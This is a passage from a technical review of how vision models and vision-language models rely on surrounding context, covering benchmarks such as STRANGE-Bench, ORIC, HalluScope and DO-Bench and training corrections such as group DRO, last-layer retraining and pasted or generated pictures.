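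The size of the gaps is less certain than the decimals suggest. Of the 64 classes, 28 have fewer than three atypical pictures. The result also depends on the cutoff used to define typical and atypical companions. For a Co-DINO trained in the standard way, the gap was 9.2 points with the top and bottom fifths of companions, but 4.9 with the top and bottom tenths and 3.9 with the top and bottom 30 percent. If unusual companions alone caused the gap, it should be wider with the tenths, where the contrast is sharper. Each cutoff selects different pictures and partly different classes, which probably explains the variation, but if so, part of the 9.2-point gap also comes from the choice of pictures. A gap did remain at every cutoff for all eight versions of the detector compared.

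Gairola and colleagues also tested whether the gap depends on using COCO's own statistics. When they chose the typical and atypical companions by NPMI in Objects365 instead, the gaps on COCO pictures shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, depending on the model, but every model still had a gap.

### STRANGE-Bench

About half of all pairs of COCO classes never appear together in the test photographs, so those photographs can't be used to test how a model handles pairs such as a giraffe and a toaster. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated the 5,523 scenes in their benchmark, STRANGE-Bench. Each scene has a target object and up to five other objects, which are either all typical or all atypical for the target. In a further group of scenes, the other objects never or almost never appear with the target in COCO's training pictures.

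A small language model arranges the objects in each scene and writes a caption that gives their positions, and an image generator draws the scene from the caption. Another program then outlines the objects. Two rounds of automatic checks reject scenes with missing objects and most scenes with extra ones, such as an unrequested sink beside a toothbrush. Of the generated scenes, 44.6 percent passed both rounds. The objects in typical and atypical scenes are about the same size and in similar positions, which is hard to arrange with photographs.

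The table shows how the gap changes as the number of companions grows. With no companion, it compares a natural background with an unusual one. The DINOv3 model in the table had its whole network, not just its last layer, trained further on COCO.

| Companions | DINOv3, typical (F1) | DINOv3, atypical (F1) | DINOv3, gap | Co-DINO, gap (AP) | Grounding DINO, gap (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
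| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 34.3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

Adding typical companions hardly affected DINOv3, but adding four atypical ones cut its score by nearly half, so clutter does not explain the loss. The two detectors lost much less. Detectors also handled new sites better than classifiers in the camera-trap results. A detector has to find a region for each object, which may limit the influence of the rest of the picture. But F1 also exaggerates the contrast, because it counts an object as found only if its probability is at least 0.5. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore counts as a miss, whereas AP depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

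A generator might also draw objects badly when their company is strange. To test this, raters looked at 100 scenes with the target alone and 100 in which it appeared with companions from the never-together group, and listed everything they could identify. They named the target in 98.3 percent of the first group and 97.3 percent of the second. The fine-tuned DINOv3 recognised it in 98.0 and 67.0 percent. Recall fell by 1 point for people and by 31 points for the model, so the objects were there to be seen. (The raters worked with an earlier version of the benchmark that had passed fewer checks, which makes their success more convincing, if anything.)

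This is the cleanest comparison of people and machines on missing context so far, although it involves only a few raters and one model. Davenport and Potter found that people named fewer objects in mismatched settings, but their participants saw each picture for only 80 milliseconds, so the two results don't conflict. Five other raters, given only the names of 200 pairs of objects, judged how often each pair occurs together in real life. Their answers closely matched NPMI, with a rank correlation of 0.81. NPMI is therefore better supported as a measure of what people find unusual than Bersch and colleagues' distance, which nobody has compared with human judgements.

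### More data or a larger model

OpenCLIP was trained on five times as many pictures as CLIP, and it has the larger gap. On the COCO photographs the difference is only 1.5 points, which is small given how much the gap varies with the choice of pictures. On STRANGE-Bench the average gap was 14.7 points for OpenCLIP and 10.8 for CLIP, with image networks of the same size.

The average gap on STRANGE-Bench also grew across three generations of DINO. It was 19.3 points for the first, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, 21.5 for the second, trained on 142 million, and 23.9 for the third, trained on 1.7 billion. The networks were again about the same size, and only a new last layer was trained on COCO.

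Larger networks did better. Among OpenCLIP networks trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, the gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest to 11.4 for a large one and 11.0 for a still larger one, so the improvement had nearly stopped. DINOv3's gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points, and its score in the never-together scenes rose from 19.0 to 52.8.

Gairola and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not a solution, and for the scales they tested that is right. That more data widens the gap is harder to establish. OpenCLIP's pictures come from a different source than CLIP's, and each generation of DINO changed the training method as well as the data. A wider gap is also compatible with better recognition in both kinds of scene, if the typical scenes gained more. What the comparisons do rule out is that a thousandfold increase in ordinary pictures makes the problem go away. This fits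 the argument that more pictures of the same kind leave the share of exceptions where it was. Nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models on equally large collections that differ only in how varied the companions are, which would be the proper test of the hope. (Gairola and colleagues did change the companions in smaller training sets, as a correction, which comes later.)

### Models that answer questions about pictures

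The vision-language models used in chatbots connect an image network, often CLIP's, to a language model, which takes the image's features and a question and produces an answer in text. Context can now influence the answer in three ways: the image features may mix an object with its surroundings, the language model has learned from text that chairs go with tables, and the question may suggest an answer.

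The usual test of such models is POPE (2023), a set of yes-or-no questions about 500 COCO pictures, such as "Is there a truck in the image?" The hardest questions with the answer "no" are about absent objects that often appear with the objects in the picture. Answering "yes" to one of these is a context-only error. Xu, Wang and colleagues (*Causal-HalBench*, 2026) tested seven models with public weights from 2024 or 2025, which answered 85.9 to 88.7 percent of POPE's questions correctly.

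Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, thought the POPE questions were too easy. They took 50 of them on which four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100. They kept the pictures and the correct answers but changed the object in each question. For a picture of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle that was in the picture instead of a bat. For a rural scene with a cow, they asked about an absent sheep instead of an absent truck. F1 fell to about 60, close to what guessing would give.

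Some of the fall may come from the objects' size and their resemblance to one another instead of from context. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the pictures were the same, but the objects differed. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller than the bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck.

Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO pictures. For the "yes" questions, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a picture, without the picture, and asked whether a smaller object would be likely there. They kept the objects it labelled unlikely. For the "no" questions, they used CLIP to find absent objects that match the look of the scene. The table gives results for some of the 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and for one detector. The F1 is the average of the scores for "yes" and "no".

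| Model | F1 | Unexpected objects missed (%) | Absent but expected objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.6 | 25.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 78.6 | 29.1 | 11.4 |
| InternVL3-9B | 76.9 | 28.5 | 17.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 74.8 | 18.4 | 31.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 74.4 | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 72.5 | 8.3 | 44.9 |

Models with similar F1 scores make different errors. GPT-5 missed unexpected objects more than twice as often as it reported absent ones, while LLaVA-1.6 did the opposite. This partly reflects how readily a model answers "yes", which a developer could shift in either direction without changing how well the model recognises objects.

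The choice of questions also affects the ranking. The "yes" questions concern objects that GPT-5 rated as unlikely, so they may be harder for GPT-5 than for other models, just as CounterAnimal's hard set is hard for CLIP. They also favour small objects, so Li and colleagues compared recall on POPE and ORIC within three size classes. GPT-5's recall was lower on ORIC in all three, so size does not fully explain the difference. The drop was 10 points for small objects (from 78 percent on POPE to 68 percent on ORIC), 17 for medium ones and 10 for large ones.

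### Changing the picture instead of the question

Erasing or replacing an object shows more directly whether an answer depends on it, as Shetty and colleagues had found with classifiers. Xu and colleagues did this with nine vision-language models. They used an image generator to replace one object in a COCO photograph with another that rarely appears alongside the rest of the scene, for example replacing a skier with a bear. They made 1,387 such pictures from 757 photographs and checked them by hand.

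They then asked about an object that stayed in the picture, absent objects that usually appear with the one they had removed, and the new object. The table shows error rates, in percent, calculated from their accuracies.

| Model | Remaining object missed, before | After | Absent objects reported, before | After | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
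| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0 | 14.4 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1 | 13.9 | 27.6 | 20.5 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2 | 22.1 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0 | 31.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1 | 26.2 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 21.4 |

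Every model missed the remaining object 2 to 8 points more often after its companion was removed. Some of this increase may come from damage to the remaining object, because Xu and colleagues widened the outline of the removed object before filling it in, which they acknowledge can spoil objects next to it.

The false reports are better evidence, because damage to a picture would not obviously make a model report fewer absent objects. Kimi-VL's false reports fell from 24.8 to 14.6 percent when one object changed, so that object had suggested many of the absent objects it reported. InternVL2.5's fell by 7 points and MiniCPM-o's by 3. For the other six models, the change was 1.5 points or less. Either these six rely little on any single accompanying object, or the rest of the scene is enough to suggest the absent one.

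Xu and colleagues also treat a high miss rate for the new object as a sign of reliance on context. They suggest that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more affected than older ones because they learned from more data, but their figures don't support this. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3 percent of the out-of-place new objects and 30.0 percent of ordinary objects in the untouched photographs. Six of the nine models recognised the new objects more often than the ordinary ones. The new objects may simply be larger, and there are no results for the same objects in their usual surroundings to compare these figures with.

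All of these tests start from COCO and a list of its objects. DASH and SpurLens, both from 2025, instead search for pictures or cues that make a vision-language model report an object that isn't there, much as Neuhaus and colleagues did for classifiers.

### The pull of the scene and the pull of the wording

A classifier receives only a picture. A vision-language model also receives a question, and "What colour is the chair?" implies that there is a chair. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark in April 2026, HalluScope, to measure the two influences. For each of 3,000 COCO pictures, it has four questions:

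- whether an object that is in the picture is there, such as a baseball bat;
- whether a random absent object is there, such as a statue;
- whether an absent object that usually goes with the others is there, such as a baseball cap;
- a question that takes this last object for granted, such as what logo appears on the batter's cap.

They chose the third object by adding up how strongly each candidate is associated with everything in the picture and taking the highest-scoring one that their checks found absent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and an answer to the last question is correct if it rejects the false assumption. The two columns on the right are calculated from the others. The pull of the scene is the drop in accuracy when the absent object is usual for the scene instead of random, and the pull of the wording is the further drop when the question assumes that the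 object is there.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Usual absent | False assumption | Pull of the scene | Pull of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 | 11.1 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| Molmo-7B | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 | 24.4 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 48.3 |

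The wording and the scene both have a large influence. InternVL3.5 recognised nearly every object that was present, but it also wrongly reported 6 percent of absent objects chosen at random and 35 percent of absent objects that usually appear in such scenes. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the scene. This holds for four of the five models here, although the two influences are about equal for Qwen2.5-VL. It does not hold for InternVL3.5.

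The measured effect of the scene is probably somewhat too high. Programs rather than people confirmed that the objects were absent, and they checked the most plausible candidates first. If a program misses a hard-to-see cap, the benchmark counts the model's correct "yes" as an error. This will happen more often with objects that fit the scene, such as caps at a baseball game, than with objects that don't, such as statues.

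The influences of the scene and of the question's wording are also not fully separate. Khayatan and colleagues put false assumptions only into questions about objects that suit the scene. Asking for the colour of an absent giraffe in an office would show the effect of the wording alone. An assumption in a question is usually sound evidence that the object is present, just as a table is evidence of a chair, because people rarely ask about the colour of a chair that isn't there. The model goes wrong by giving this evidence more weight than a clear picture.

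Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies in *DO-Bench*, also from April 2026. They generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object, and used an image editor to remove an object that would normally be there. They asked the models about both objects in four ways. One is a neutral question about whether the object is in the image. The other three begin with a false claim, made with increasing certainty. For the object that is present, the claim begins "I suspect there is no", "I believe there is no" or "I am certain there is no". For the removed object, the claim is that it is there. The picture stays the same, so any change in the answers comes from the wording.

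Their robustness score averages a model's errors over the four versions:

$$100\,\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\Big)$$

where $A$ is the average share of present objects that the model denies and $B$ the average share of removed objects that it reports. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.5, GPT-5.2 scored 84.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.5. The 14 models with public weights, all of them older, scored between 8.4 and 65.7. Size helped them only up to a point. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the score rose from 53.4 for the smallest model to 63.3 for the second largest and was 61.6 for the largest.

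Wang and colleagues call this robustness to "contextual priors", but the context is mostly the user's claim. The neutral version, in which only the scene can mislead the model, makes up one sixth of the score. The high scores of the three newest models therefore show that these models usually resist a user who contradicts the picture, but the scores are weaker evidence that the models have stopped relying on the scene.

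In a separate test with neutral wording, Wang and colleagues cropped the pictures to the out-of-place object, either with its immediate neighbours or nearly alone. Most models then gave fewer answers denying that the object was there. Across both crops, the denial rate was still 12.5 percent for GPT-5.2, 11.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Cropping removes the misleading scene but also enlarges the object, so either change could explain the improvement. The wider scene can't explain the remaining errors, because the closest crops leave out almost all of it.

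## Attempts to reduce the reliance and what they cost

Besides enlarging networks and datasets, researchers have changed how classifiers train so that they rely less on surroundings. Erasing objects from training pictures, splitting the features in two, and removing a cue's contribution with SpuFix each helped in some tests. Other methods give more weight to rare combinations of object and surroundings, retrain only the last layer, or add pictures of objects in unusual surroundings. Reweighting and retraining reduce accuracy in usual scenes, while adding pictures mostly does not. However, pictures made by pasting in objects have helped far more on artificial scenes than on real photographs.

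### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test whether training could keep a classifier accurate on rare combinations of object and background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95 percent of each type have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds against forest, 1,057 waterbirds against water, 184 landbirds against water and only 56 waterbirds against forest.

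These four combinations are the groups, and the main score is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g\; \text{accuracy}_g$$

A classifier that used only the background would correctly label 95 percent of pictures in a set with the same proportions as the training data, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all pictures. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), lowers the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. It works as follows:

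1. Give every group $g$ a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, pick a training picture from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Groups with high losses gain weight.
4. Adjust the network as in ordinary training, but multiply the size of the step by $q_g$.

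Group DRO is not enough by itself, because a ResNet-50 can memorise all the training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's loss is then near zero, which leaves no worst group to improve. With default settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 60.0 percent after ordinary training and 76.9 percent with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement, which fits their face dataset, where both methods scored 41.1 percent, better than it fits Waterbirds.

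They then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit every picture. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 percent with group DRO but fell to 21.3 percent with ordinary training, because the network no longer fitted the exceptions. Finally, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in the group, because small groups are easier to memorise. For $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. With this change, worst-group accuracy reached 90.5 percent.

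Drawing training pictures equally often from each of the four groups achieves most of the improvement that group DRO does. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 percent for ordinary training, 88.0 percent for equal sampling, and 91.4 percent for group DRO. Average accuracy on pictures mixed in the training proportions fell from 97.0 percent with ordinary training to 95.1 percent with equal sampling and 93.5 percent with group DRO, so group DRO more than doubled the error rate.

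Someone also has to know the cue and label it in every training picture, though the labels can be rough. On the faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the gender labels and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

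### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in a forest may never have learned what the birds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two possibilities by putting the test birds on plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for networks with ordinary training.

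| Training birds with the matching background | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained only on images of birds against their usual backgrounds recognised the birds once the background was removed. It had learned the birds' features, but the background had outweighed them.

Kirichenko and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with one fitted on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from the four groups. A penalty set many of the new weights to zero. They repeated the fit ten times with different balanced selections and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, about as high as with group DRO, and nobody had to label the backgrounds of the training pictures. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, about the same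 drop as with group DRO.

The network had first been trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so it may have learned the birds' features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit in one half and a harder picture in the other. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of training images, a network given a new last layer could classify the harder pictures almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. It did poorly only when the digit always matched the label and the harder pictures showed vehicles. This supports the idea that a network can contain information about an object that hardly affects its answer.

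Retraining only a classifier's last layer is not always sufficient for robustness. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious cues.

### Correcting one cue can expose another

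Waterbirds has one misleading cue, but most photographs have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test two at once, in a task where the classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow (*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, 2025). Training images of urban cars are 95 percent biased towards urban backgrounds and urban objects, and those of country cars towards rural ones (*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, 2024). Each class has 4,000 training images, with separate labels for the car, the background and the second object. A tester can therefore measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when only the background, only the second object, or neither matches the car.

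Li and colleagues tested existing corrections on UrbanCars and ImageNet and found that reducing reliance on one cue increased reliance on others. They called this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the fairground game in which another mole pops up whenever a player hits one. They designed their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, to reduce reliance on several cues at once.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, showed that accuracy can fall in this way even if the classifier gives the second cue no more weight than before. In Alavi's linear model, every cue has a strength $s$. A picture's margin is

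$$M = s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j$$

and the classifier is right if $M$ is positive. A corrected cue drops out of the sums.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the car has strength 2, the background 3 and the second object 4. An urban car on a country road beside a fire hydrant has a margin of 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, so the classifier gets it right. If training then removes the influence of the second object, the margin falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong, because the hydrant no longer offsets the background. For an urban car on a country road beside a cow, the margin rises from −5 to −1, and the answer is wrong either way.

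Alavi proved that in this model the worst-group accuracy never falls as a correction covers more cues, although accuracy on particular groups can fall. Testing one cue at a time can therefore make a useful correction look harmful. A correction does not have to cover every cue, because the classifier gets every group right once the object outweighs the remaining cues combined. Deep networks showed the predicted pattern on both artificial and real images.

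### Pasting objects among unusual companions

Changing the training pictures can weaken many cues at once. Gairola and colleagues pasted up to about 20 extra objects into each COCO photograph, at random positions, and favoured objects that seldom appear with what is already there. For each picture, the program takes the class $a$ of the largest object and chooses a class $j$ to paste with probability

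$$P(j \mid a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,A(a,j)\big), \qquad A(a,j) = \frac{1 - \text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

$A$ is 0 for two classes that always appear together and 1 for two that never do. With $\beta = 0$, every class is equally likely to be pasted, and a larger $\beta$ makes unusual companions more likely. Gairola and colleagues used 3.5. In the made-up example from earlier, a toaster had an NPMI of 0.61 with a microwave and −0.19 with a car. At that value of $\beta$, the program would paste a car into a picture of a toaster about 4 times as often as a microwave. It would paste a giraffe, which never appears with a toaster in COCO's training pictures, about 17 times as often as a microwave.

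The rule applies only late in training. A network first trains with plain pasting, which ignores what is already in the picture. Partway through, a copy branches off and trains with the rule and 7,805 generated scenes of unusual combinations. The final network is the average of the copy and the original. The table gives F1 scores and typicality gaps, in points, for DINOv3 with the whole network trained on COCO.

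| Training | COCO, typical | COCO, atypical | COCO gap | STRANGE-Bench gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Plain pasting, real objects | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Plain pasting, real and generated objects | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| The same, then the sampling rule | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

The gap fell by 1.6 points on COCO photographs and by 23.0 points on the synthetic scenes of STRANGE-Bench. Nearly all of this came from plain pasting, which reduced the gap by 1.4 and 22.9 points without the rule. Over four training runs of each, the average COCO gap was 4.2 points without the rule and 4.1 with it. Most objects drawn at random from 80 classes are unusual companions anyway, so the small difference is unsurprising. Most scores were slightly higher with the rule, but the extra scenes and the averaging may have contributed to that.

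Removing accompanying objects worked less well than adding unusual ones. Gairola and colleagues took COCO photographs containing exactly two classes of object, erased one class and kept the label of the other. The gap on STRANGE-Bench narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, while the COCO gap widened from 4.8 to 5.2. They suggest that this training prepares a network for objects that appear alone, but not for objects in unusual combinations. The erasing also affected fewer than a third of the training pictures, which may partly explain the result.

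### Why synthetic scenes improved more than photographs

There was more to gain on STRANGE-Bench, where the gap started at 22.2 points, compared with 5.5 on COCO. Its atypical scenes are also more extreme, because they can have four companions that are all unusual, while a COCO photograph needs only one to count as atypical. Part of the COCO gap probably comes from other differences between the two sets of photographs, which changing the companions cannot remove.

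The shared image generator is a more serious concern. The 7,805 extra scenes came from the same program as the benchmark, and some of the pasted objects came from a smaller version of its generator, so the network may have become familiar with the look of this generator's images. Gairola and colleagues found that the gap was still gone in scenes whose classes never appeared in the generated training scenes, but the pasted objects included those classes. The advantage also remained when they redrew some of the test scenes with the smaller generator, but they ran this check only on detectors, and the smaller generator had supplied some of the pasted objects.

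The results from pasting only real objects are better evidence. This method cut the synthetic gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points, so most of the improvement does not depend on generated pictures.

The gain did not carry over to new photographs. On Objects365, with companions ranked by that collection's own statistics, the gap was 7.9 points after standard training and 7.7 with the full method. The score on atypical photographs rose from 32.2 to 32.3. Pasting real objects did slightly better, with a gap of 7.5 points and a score of 33.7 on atypical photographs.

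In the same experiments, retraining only the last layer worked less well than training the whole network. When Gairola and colleagues kept DINOv3's features fixed and trained a new last layer, plain pasting with real and generated objects left a gap of 8.1 points on STRANGE-Bench, compared with −0.7 when the whole network could change.

### Generated training pictures

Pasting an object into a photograph can leave it floating in mid-air, and so can erasing the person who was using it, as when a program removes a skier but keeps the skis. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, had an image generator redraw the whole picture instead. For a photograph of a person with a handbag, they first adjusted the generator so that a made-up word stood for everything except the person and the handbag. They then asked for "a photo of handbag" against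 that background, or for a handbag and a dog. Another network checked the results and discarded pictures that still showed the person.

They tested this on the 20 COCO classes that Singh and colleagues had found to depend most on a companion. The table gives mAP, including results for the older corrections, which Liang and colleagues retrained for comparison.

| Training | Without the companion | With the companion | The other 60 classes |
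|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.1 | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| More weight for images without the companion | 28.2 | 59.9 | 72.1 |
| Feature splitting | 26.8 | 64.1 | 72.4 |
| 18,000 generated pictures | 27.2 | 65.6 | 73.1 |
| 96,000 generated pictures | 29.5 | 66.4 | 73.5 |

Training with generated images gave the best result on photographs without the companion object, and was the only correction here that also improved results on photographs with it. The test photographs are real. But several of these classes have only a handful of test photographs without the companion, so the 5.4-point gain on those photographs is less certain than it looks.

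It is also unclear how much the classifier's dependence on companions changed. The bias score, which compares its probabilities with and without the companion, improved in only 3 of 14 classes. Classes that the method did not target also improved, so part of the benefit may be better recognition in general. The generator also introduced new pairs of objects that often appear together, such as wine glasses and dining tables.

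Checking the pictures matters because an editor can spoil the object and leave the label in place. Alavi calculated how many such mistakes training can tolerate before some group fails:

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

Here $p$ is how often the object indicates the right label, and $R$ is the combined strength of the cues that the edits leave unchanged. If the object indicates the right label 99 percent of the time and one remaining cue does so 95 percent of the time, the limit is about 4 percent of the edited pictures. If no cue remains, the limit is 50 percent. The formula holds for a linear model with unlimited data, so it can suggest which factors matter but does not give a safety margin for real networks.

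### Comparing the corrections

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that researchers have seldom tested these methods against one another. The methods also require different information. The table lists what each one needs and what it has achieved.

| Correction | What someone must know beforehand | Accuracy in usual scenes | Gain on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
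| Group DRO | the cue, labelled in every training picture | falls | large for faces, small for objects in varied settings |
| Last-layer retraining | the cue, labelled in a small balanced set | falls | large for faces |
| Pasting | outlines of objects, but no particular cue | about the same or higher | small on COCO, almost none on Objects365 |
| Generated pictures | each object's main companion, and outlines of both | rises slightly | moderate, on few test images |

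The faces are real photographs, and both group DRO and last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on them by about 40 points. But the cue is the person's gender, which is not part of the surroundings. NICO, which has 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting, is closer to the subject. Liang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on it of 35.0 percent for standard training, 37.8 percent for group DRO and 49.2 percent with their generated pictures. Average accuracy was 85.3, 83.2 and 85.8 percent, respectively. The difference in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO is within the variation between runs. Pictures generated from plain captions did not help the worst group (33.5 percent), so the benefit depends on how the pictures are generated.

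The older corrections have similar requirements. Feature splitting starts from known pairs of objects, erasing needs outlines, and SpuFix needs a person to look through the features of every class. Alavi tried to find the cues automatically by having language and vision models compare the pictures a classifier gets wrong with those it gets right with high confidence. When the program could choose from a ready-made list of exact edits, its results on Waterbirds and UrbanCars were better than those of methods that use group labels. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on standard training in five of six tests but did worse than with the exact edits.

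### Whether a correction throws away useful evidence

Context is often informative, so a classifier that ignores it should make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Suppose the object indicates the right label in 90 percent of pictures and the background does so in 95 percent. A classifier that uses only the object will then be five percentage points less accurate than one that follows the background, on pictures of the same kind. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a classifier on mixed backgrounds, it lost a little accuracy on the original pictures of ImageNet-9, and they give this explanation for the loss.

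Group DRO and last-layer retraining lose accuracy on Waterbirds partly because they give up a cue that was correct 95 percent of the time. Methods that use pasted or generated pictures have much less of this problem because they keep the original photographs, or most of what is in them, in the training set, so a classifier can still learn that skiers tend to have skis. Scores in usual scenes held up or rose with most of these methods, which suggests that a classifier can depend less on context and still benefit from it.

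When there is a real trade-off, the right choice depends on which pictures the classifier will be used on and which mistakes matter. In a hospital's archive, a chest drain is excellent evidence of a collapsed lung, so a classifier that ignored drains would probably score lower there. But patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet would lose nothing, because they don't have a drain.
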